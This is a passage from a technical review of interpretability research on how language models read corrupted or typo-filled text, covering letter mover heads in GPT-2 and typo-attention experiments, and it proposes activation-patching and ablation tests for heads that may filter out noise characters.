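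One possible reply is that early recovery matters most, since most of Llama's recovery comes late. This fits the data within a model family. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion, and early recovery gets stronger with size. Gemma-2 shows the same trend, losing 33.7 points at 2 billion parameters and 3.5 at 9 billion. But larger models are better at most things, so size could be improving recovery and accuracy separately.

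Mistral-7B fits this reply less well. Its recovery through the layers is broadly similar to Qwen2.5-7B's, yet it loses 58.4 points on ARC-Easy and falls to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences between model families to any single design feature.

These comparisons don't refute the claim that each model needs word recovery. A model could rebuild the words and then fail for another reason, such as the strange format of the prompt disrupting its answer. Conversely, Qwen may rebuild many words in a form that doesn't match its input embeddings, which would make its score too low. The recovery score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model reads and is best used to compare the same model with and without an intervention.

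The study also did not require any head to separate letters from noise, because every character in its prompts belonged to the original text. It therefore does not test Zhuo and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to focus on the clean characters. For Qwen3-30B, this filtering is the larger part of handling injected text, since the selectors cause nearly all of its loss under injection.

Yang and colleagues also masked every head in a layer at once. They say the heads and neurons responsible still need to be identified.

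### Heads that move letters in GPT-2

Researchers have identified the individual heads involved in a simpler letter task, forming acronyms. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) examines how the smallest GPT-2 turns a phrase like "The Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". The researchers used 800 invented phrases, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The tokeniser splits each of these words into its capital letter and the rest. On average, the model scored the correct letter 2.22 above the highest-scoring wrong letter, which makes the correct letter about nine times as likely.

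They used activation patching in the damaging direction, copying activations from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original. For each letter, they made three kinds of altered prompt:

- To find the components that carry the letter itself, they replaced the word that supplies it.
- To see whether the model uses earlier words to keep its place, they replaced those words.
- For the same reason, they replaced the acronym letters already written.

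With the first kind, four heads, which García-Carrasco and colleagues call letter mover heads, stood out for all three letters. At the position where the model is about to write a letter, they attend mostly to the capital letter of the corresponding word. The MLPs did not matter, which makes sense because the task mainly requires moving a letter from one place to another. Four more heads help carry information about the previous word, which the model uses to predict the next letter.

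To test whether these eight heads are enough, the researchers replaced the output of each of the other 136 heads with its average over the whole dataset. The model did as well as before, or slightly better. Adding back the strongest letter mover head alone raised the score difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. However, the averages keep whatever the 800 prompts have in common, such as the position of each word. The eight heads are enough for prompts with this exact layout, but the model may need other heads for phrases that vary more.

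García-Carrasco and colleagues also used only the model's weights to check what the heads output. They passed the vector for each capital letter through the output-value parts of the four heads and then through the final matrix. Together, the heads turned a capital letter with a space before it, as at the start of a word, into the same letter without the space, as in an acronym. The pattern was clear for the four heads combined but faint for the strongest head alone, so they could have missed it by looking at one head at a time.

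They also tested how the letter mover heads get information about which word comes first. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third capitals made almost no difference to where the strongest of these heads attended. Its attention depended instead on the attention weights from each capital to the prompt's first token in earlier heads, which tend to decrease further into the text. Swapping those weights between the two capitals shifted the strongest head's attention from the first capital towards the third. Heads that attend to the first token and seem to do nothing useful may therefore provide a rough measure of position.

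Of the heads in these studies, letter mover heads come closest to being clean-character heads with a known function. Their attention pattern was only the starting point, and the evidence for their function comes from the patching, the test with eight heads and the analysis of the weights. The task is easier than reading corrupted text because each capital is already a separate token and the model copies letters without combining them into a word. Models seem to need the MLPs to combine the pieces of split words.

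Later work has treated the acronym circuit as a reference case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes it as one of its tasks and describes the same three groups of heads. *MechRL* (2026), which cites the acronym study, used reinforcement learning to train a single system to find circuits for twelve behaviors in the same small GPT-2. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applied activation patching to a different task, letter counting, and covered whole layers, single heads and MLPs at every position.

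### Restoring attention in text with typos

Zhu and colleagues intervened on models reading damaged text. Typos split words into unusual fragments, which often receive a larger share of the attention than their share of the prompt. In one maths problem, fragments received 67% of the attention in four middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

They first tried reducing the attention to tokens with unusual hidden states:

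new weight(i, j) = weight(i, j) / (1 + exp(λ s(j)))

Here s(j) is the distance between token j's hidden state and the average hidden state, and λ is 0.5 or 0.9. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model uses the fragments to partly reconstruct the intended words, so attention to them is not just a distraction.

The formula is not selective enough to show this. Even a token at the average loses half its attention, and with λ at 0.5, a token at a distance of 10 from the average loses more than 99%. The first token of the prompt often has an extreme hidden state, so it would probably lose nearly all its attention whether or not the text contained typos.

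In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues separated the effect of attention from that of content. They matched each token of the corrupted text to a token of the clean text, then gave the model the attention scores from the clean run, the clean token vectors, or both. When a clean word corresponds to K fragments, copying its score to each of them would multiply the word's total attention by K, so they subtracted log K from each copy. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change restored on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters. A negative number means that the model did worse than it did without any intervention.

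| Taken from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token vectors | 56% | 25% | −27% | 21% |
| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% | −50% |
| Accuracy lost to typos, in points | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |

The estimates are rough, especially for Qwen, where typos caused a drop of only 14 points, so small changes produce large percentages. But restoring clean attention alone was significantly harmful in every model except Mistral. Restoring both helped significantly in every model except Qwen. That benefit is less surprising, because restoring both nearly rebuilds the clean run.

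According to Zhu and colleagues, the harm occurs because attention to the right place still picks up the wrong content if the word there is damaged. That would directly challenge any account in which attending to the right tokens is enough to recover the meaning.

The results of Yang and colleagues suggest another explanation. In the clean run, "problem" is a single token, so no head has to join its pieces. A head that always attends to the previous token goes from "problem" to the word before it. If a typo splits the word into "por" and "blem", the same head would normally link "blem" to "por", but with the clean scores it skips "por" and attends to the word before the typo. Clean attention might hurt the model by preventing it from reassembling the word. Restoring the clean scores only between different words, and leaving attention within each word unchanged, would help separate the two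 explanations.

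## How could one test whether these heads remove the noise?

No published experiment appears to have intervened on the clean-character heads specifically. Yang and colleagues masked attention within words, but in all heads at once and on text without noise. Tsuji and colleagues switched off selected heads, but chose them for their reaction to typos. Zhu and colleagues changed attention in every head of models that were reading typos. The test below is therefore a proposal that builds on published methods. The steps are to find the heads, block parts of their attention, swap their outputs between two matched inputs, and finally either remove them or disable most other heads to see whether they suffice.

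The filtering hypothesis, as I'll call it, is that these heads help a model read noisy text by passing on information from the clean characters and leaving out the noise. Zhuo and colleagues suggest something close to this.

### Measuring the outcome in a single forward pass

Accuracy on whole maths problems is a poor measure for this test, because models often restate a problem before solving it. An intervention that made the model restate problems less often could lower accuracy without affecting how well it reads. The effect can be large. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters, 158 problems (about 12%) went from a wrong answer with no restatement to a right answer with a correct restatement.

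A better outcome is the model's prediction for a single token. The prompt could contain a corrupted sentence such as "The robe takes 2 bolts", followed by a clean question ("How many bolts does the robe take?") and the start of an answer. The next token should be the number, so the model has no chance to rewrite anything. One can then compare the scores, or logits, that the model gives to the right number and to a wrong one:

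D = logit("2") − logit("5")

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) both recommend this logit difference. Accuracy misses any change too small to alter the top answer. The change in probability depends heavily on the starting point. For example, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 27% to 73%.

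Measuring probability can also miss heads that make the model worse. Zhang and Nanda studied one such head in GPT-2. The right answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The measured drop was 0.022, too small to stand out from the other heads, but the effect was visible in the logit difference. Some clean-character heads may also be harmful, and measuring only probability could miss them.

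The logit difference, D, can also mislead, because breaking the model can look like progress. Suppose D is 4 when the number in the sentence is 2 and −4 when it is 5. An intervention on the second sentence that removes the model's information about the number brings D to about 0, halfway to its value for the first. Researchers should therefore also report the log probability of each answer.

### Finding the heads

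The noise should vary in spacing, so that a head can't score well just by attending a fixed distance back. It should also be light enough that the model can still read the text. The table shows how Qwen3-30B did on GSM8K without thinking, and the clean-attention score expected by chance if each selector is one token.

| Selectors after each character | Chance score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
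| 0 or 1 | 0.67 | 55.2% |
| Exactly 1 | 0.50 | 43.4% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.50 | 25.8% |
| 1 or 2 | 0.40 | 12.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 5.5% |

One or two selectors per character seems a reasonable compromise, because with none the tokeniser could merge neighbouring letters. If one and two are equally likely, a head that attends a fixed distance back from each clean character scores at most 0.5, so a score of 0.9 would need another explanation. The model solves few whole problems at this level, but a question about a single number should be easier. If it isn't, using fewer distinct selectors would help.

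The score should cover only attention from clean characters to earlier clean characters in the corrupted sentence. This leaves out the instructions, the first token of the prompt and each character's attention to itself. After choosing the heads on one set of texts, researchers should keep the list unchanged and check the scores on new texts. Some of the new texts could use asterisks instead of selectors, to test whether the heads ignore noise in general or only selectors.

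### Blocking attention to clean characters and to noise

The second step is to block the selected heads from attending to clean characters and then, separately, to noise. If the filtering hypothesis is right, D should fall a lot when the clean characters are blocked and should not fall when the noise is blocked.

Blocking a head's attention to clean characters can also increase the noise it passes on, depending on the method. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to clean characters and 0.2 to noise. Setting the scores of the clean characters to −∞ before the softmax, as Yang and colleagues did within words, raises the noise's share from 0.2 to 1. The head then passes on five times as much from the noise positions, so D could fall because of the extra noise rather than the missing letters. Setting the clean characters' weights to zero after the softmax removes the letters and leaves the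 noise at 0.2. Running both versions would separate the two effects.

If a head gives only 0.05 of its attention to noise, blocking the noise will change very little, so this is a weak test. A more informative test would remove the head's preference by scaling its attention weights so that clean characters get only their chance share of 0.4 and noise gets 0.6. The head would still collect some letters but would no longer filter out the noise. If D then falls sharply, the preference itself matters.

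Each treatment needs a comparison with random heads from the same layers. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly compares zeroing the output of up to 800 selected heads with zeroing the same number of random heads. It also tests whether removing heads corrects predictions that were originally wrong. For clean-character heads, a few hundred random draws would be better than one. If a treatment does more harm on the selected heads than on 195 of 200 random groups, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

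The random heads should also lose as much attention as the selected ones. Blocking clean characters removes 0.9 of the attention of a head that scores 0.9, but only 0.4 of the attention of a typical random head. Blocking them in the selected heads could therefore do more harm simply because those heads lose more attention. Researchers could correct for this by blocking random positions in the random heads until they have lost the same amount. Likewise, when researchers remove the selected heads' preference for clean characters, they should shift the same amount of attention towards noise in the random heads.

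Repeating the blocking experiment on spelled-out text without selectors would show whether the heads matter only when there is noise. A similar drop in D with and without selectors would suggest that the heads carry information about letters in general. They could still be filtering out selectors, since a head can carry letters in both texts even though only one has selectors to filter out. Removing the heads' preference for clean characters over selectors would test whether they filter.

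Finally, the code needs checking. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that their modified model gave exactly the same outputs as the original when there was no corruption to correct. They also checked that no token could attend to later ones. Both checks would be easy to repeat here.

### Patching between two inputs with the same noise

Blocking attention shows whether the heads matter, and activation patching can show what information they carry. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" may change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

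Patching from the clean version into the noisy one, the obvious choice, is difficult because their positions don't match. "2 bolts" might be two tokens when clean but 14 with one selector per character. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching, cuts both inputs to the shorter length and copies position by position. Here, that would put the activation for "bolts" on the selector after the 2. Zhu and colleagues instead used a program that matches similar stretches of text, and it found a counterpart for 99.3% of positions. But they had swapped letters in only a tenth of the words, and selectors have no counterpart in the clean text.

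A simpler solution is to corrupt both inputs. Take "2 bolts" and "5 bolts" and insert exactly the same selectors in the same places:

| Input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 2 bolts | 2, ?₁, space, ?₂, b, ?₃, o, ?₄, l, ?₅, t, ?₆, s, ?₇ |
| 5 bolts | 5, ?₁, space, ?₂, b, ?₃, o, ?₄, l, ?₅, t, ?₆, s, ?₇ |

The inputs have the same length and differ in one token. One can now copy the outputs of the selected heads from the "2" run into the "5" run and measure

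effect = [D(patched) − D("5" run)] / [D("2" run) − D("5" run)]

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model answers as if the sentence had contained 2. An effect of 0.5 might just mean that the model has lost the number, so an effect well above 0.5 would be much stronger evidence. The patch should leave out the digit's position, because the head might simply be copying the digit to the place it already occupies.

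Digits alone would make the test too easy, because each digit is already a complete token. Pairs such as "blue" and "pink" would test whether the heads carry the letters of a word. Both words have four letters, so the positions still match, but the model has to assemble the letters into a word. The sentence should make both words equally plausible, because otherwise the model could guess the right one from context.

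#### Why not use random noise in the vectors?

Another way to keep the lengths equal is to add random numbers to the vectors of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar token. When GPT-2 XL completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, random noise made a group of MLP layers around layer 16 look especially important. With swapped tokens, the peak at these layers was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

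Random noise may put the model in a state that never occurs in training. Some evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain heads in the smallest GPT-2 normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. When the second "John" was swapped for "Mary", the answer became "John" and the heads focused on that name instead. When noise was added to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after random noise (0.49).

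Text full of selectors is also unusual for a model. But with matched noise, both inputs are equally unusual, so the patch changes only the digit or word.

The result also depends on which token is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first two names, almost every method detected all three. Testing only one pair, such as "2 bolts" and "5 bolts", could similarly miss heads that matter for other words, so the test needs numbers, names and ordinary words in different places.

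#### Changing the noise and keeping the words

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. "2 bolts" and "5 bolts" can therefore show that a head carries the number, but not that it leaves out the noise. This calls for a second pair, with the same words but a different selector after the digit. For each head, one can compare how much its output changes in the two cases:

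selectivity = |output(2, ?₁) − output(5, ?₁)| / |output(2, ?₁) − output(2, ?₈)|

Each change affects one token. A head that filters should respond strongly to a changed digit and hardly at all to a changed selector, so the ratio of the first response to the second should be high. The vectors for digits may differ more from one another than the vectors for selectors do, which could raise the ratio even in heads that don't filter, so the useful comparison is with random heads from the same layer.

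Even high selectivity doesn't prove that a head does the filtering itself, because an earlier component may already have removed the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already includes the information the early head copied. A dark cell in a late layer could likewise carry the right word after other parts of the model have removed all the noise.

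Path patching lets a change in one component reach only a chosen later component, with everything else held fixed. Researchers could use it to check whether a late head's selectivity depends on earlier clean-character heads, on MLPs, or on neither.

### What should replace a removed head?

In the fourth step, one removes the selected heads and MLPs entirely. Something still has to take the place of their outputs, and the common choices can give different results:

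| Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Zero | Can put later layers in an unfamiliar state |
| The average output over many texts | Keeps whatever those texts have in common |
| The output from a different text | May add misleading information from that text |
| Random numbers with a similar distribution | May lack the structure of real outputs |

Suppose a head always writes a constant vector of length 5, plus a part of length 1 that depends on the text. Zeroing the head removes both parts. If later layers rely on the constant part, the model may fail even though the head carried nothing useful about this text. Replacing the head's output with its average removes only the part that varies. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled than zeroing, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally prefer to substitute the head's output on another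 input because that allows more precise experiments.

In noisy text, the result of mean ablation can depend on which positions are averaged together. Averaging the head's output separately over letters and selectors would keep any signal that simply marks a position as "noise", so a head that mainly marks noise would look unimportant. Averaging over all positions together would remove the mark, and a difference between the two results would suggest that later components use it.

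*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) uses the random replacement in models that process images and text to exclude heads with little effect on the output before closer analysis. The same check would be an easy way to shorten the list of clean-character heads, provided it also covers groups of heads, because heads can depend on or compensate for one another.

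### When other parts of the model compensate

Removing an important head may do surprisingly little, because later components can change their behavior and make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair in several models with up to 7 billion parameters. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

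A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit. For example, if a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which backup components replaced about 70% of the effect lost when a component was removed, and they note that the remaining 30% is usually still visible. But Rushing and Nanda found that this self-repair varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model even did better without the head. The result of a test on a few sentences could therefore depend heavily on which sentences were chosen.

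Part of the repair doesn't come from other heads or MLPs at all. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head often makes the hidden state smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains becomes larger. If S is the divisor before removal and S′ the divisor afterwards, and nothing else changes,

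change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head added 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The type of ablation affects the rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest, zeroing the head lowered the divisor in 100% of cases, replacing its output with its average did so in 98.75%, and substituting its output from another text did so in 90.66%. Zeroing can therefore make a head look more important by disrupting later layers, but also less important by enlarging what remains.

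Rushing and Nanda measured direct effects, which are most relevant to heads near the output. Clean-character heads in early layers would probably act mainly through later components, so their direct effects may be small regardless of their function. It would be better to remove these heads and look for damage in the next few layers, before the rest of the model can compensate. Researchers could measure the word recovery score there, at the end of a corrupted word. They could also recompute every head's clean-attention score after the removal. Heads whose scores jump are likely backups, and researchers could remove those too.

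### Testing groups and MLPs

Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that matter. If either of two heads can deliver a letter, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate, removing one has no effect, but restoring either one to a run in which both are broken does. If the model needs both heads, as in an AND gate, restoring only one has no effect, but removing either one does. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of test, on groups as well as single heads.

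The effect of restoring several components together often differs from the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. Similarly, in the typo experiment by Zhu and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, the separate effects of restoring clean attention and clean token vectors added up to 15% of the lost accuracy, but restoring both together recovered 71%.

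The heads and MLPs need a joint test for the same reason. A head might gather the letters of "blue" while an MLP turns them into the word. One can remove the selected heads, the early MLPs, and both, and calculate

interaction = loss(both) − loss(heads) − loss(MLPs)

where each loss is the drop in D. If the heads and MLPs form a chain, removing either one should do most of the damage. Removing both would then add little, and the interaction would be strongly negative. But MLPs do many other things, and removing a whole layer of them could simply break the model. It would be better to remove only the MLP outputs at the end of the corrupted word, and to repeat the test on the same word in clean text.

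All of these removals test whether the model needs the selected parts. To test whether those parts are sufficient, researchers could keep only them and see whether the model can still read. They could leave the selected heads and the MLPs running, and replace the outputs of all other heads with those heads' outputs from another corrupted text of the same length and spacing. They should do this only inside the corrupted sentence, because the model also needs heads to understand the question and produce the answer.

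If D stays close to normal, the selected heads and MLPs are enough to read that text. The result means more if the group is small. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than 90% with 10%. Random groups of the same size are again essential, since the MLPs might recover most of the performance with almost any heads. A score above 100% is a warning sign, because the selected group may exclude heads that normally harm performance.

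### Which results would support or refute the hypothesis?

The tests could come out in several ways:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Blocking clean characters or removing the preference for them hurts much more in the selected heads than in random ones, and their outputs respond more to letters than to selectors | The heads help the model read by filtering noise |
| Blocking clean characters hurts, but removing the preference does no more harm than in random heads | The heads carry letters, but the model doesn't rely on them to filter |
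| Blocking noise hurts | Noise positions hold useful information, perhaps copied letters |
| The heads' outputs are selective only because of earlier MLPs or other heads | The filtering happens before these heads |
| Removing the whole group and its likely backups does no more harm than removing random heads, and the other heads are enough for reading | The hypothesis is wrong for these heads |

The first result would support the hypothesis even if the selected heads weren't sufficient, since other heads could also help remove the noise. The last would be strong evidence against it, provided the model could read the corrupted sentences. A small effect from removing one head at a time would not be strong evidence against it, because of self-repair and redundancy. Researchers should choose the list of heads, the size of the effect that would count and the comparison groups before running the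 tests. With so many heads and possible measures, some combination would probably appear to support filtering by chance.
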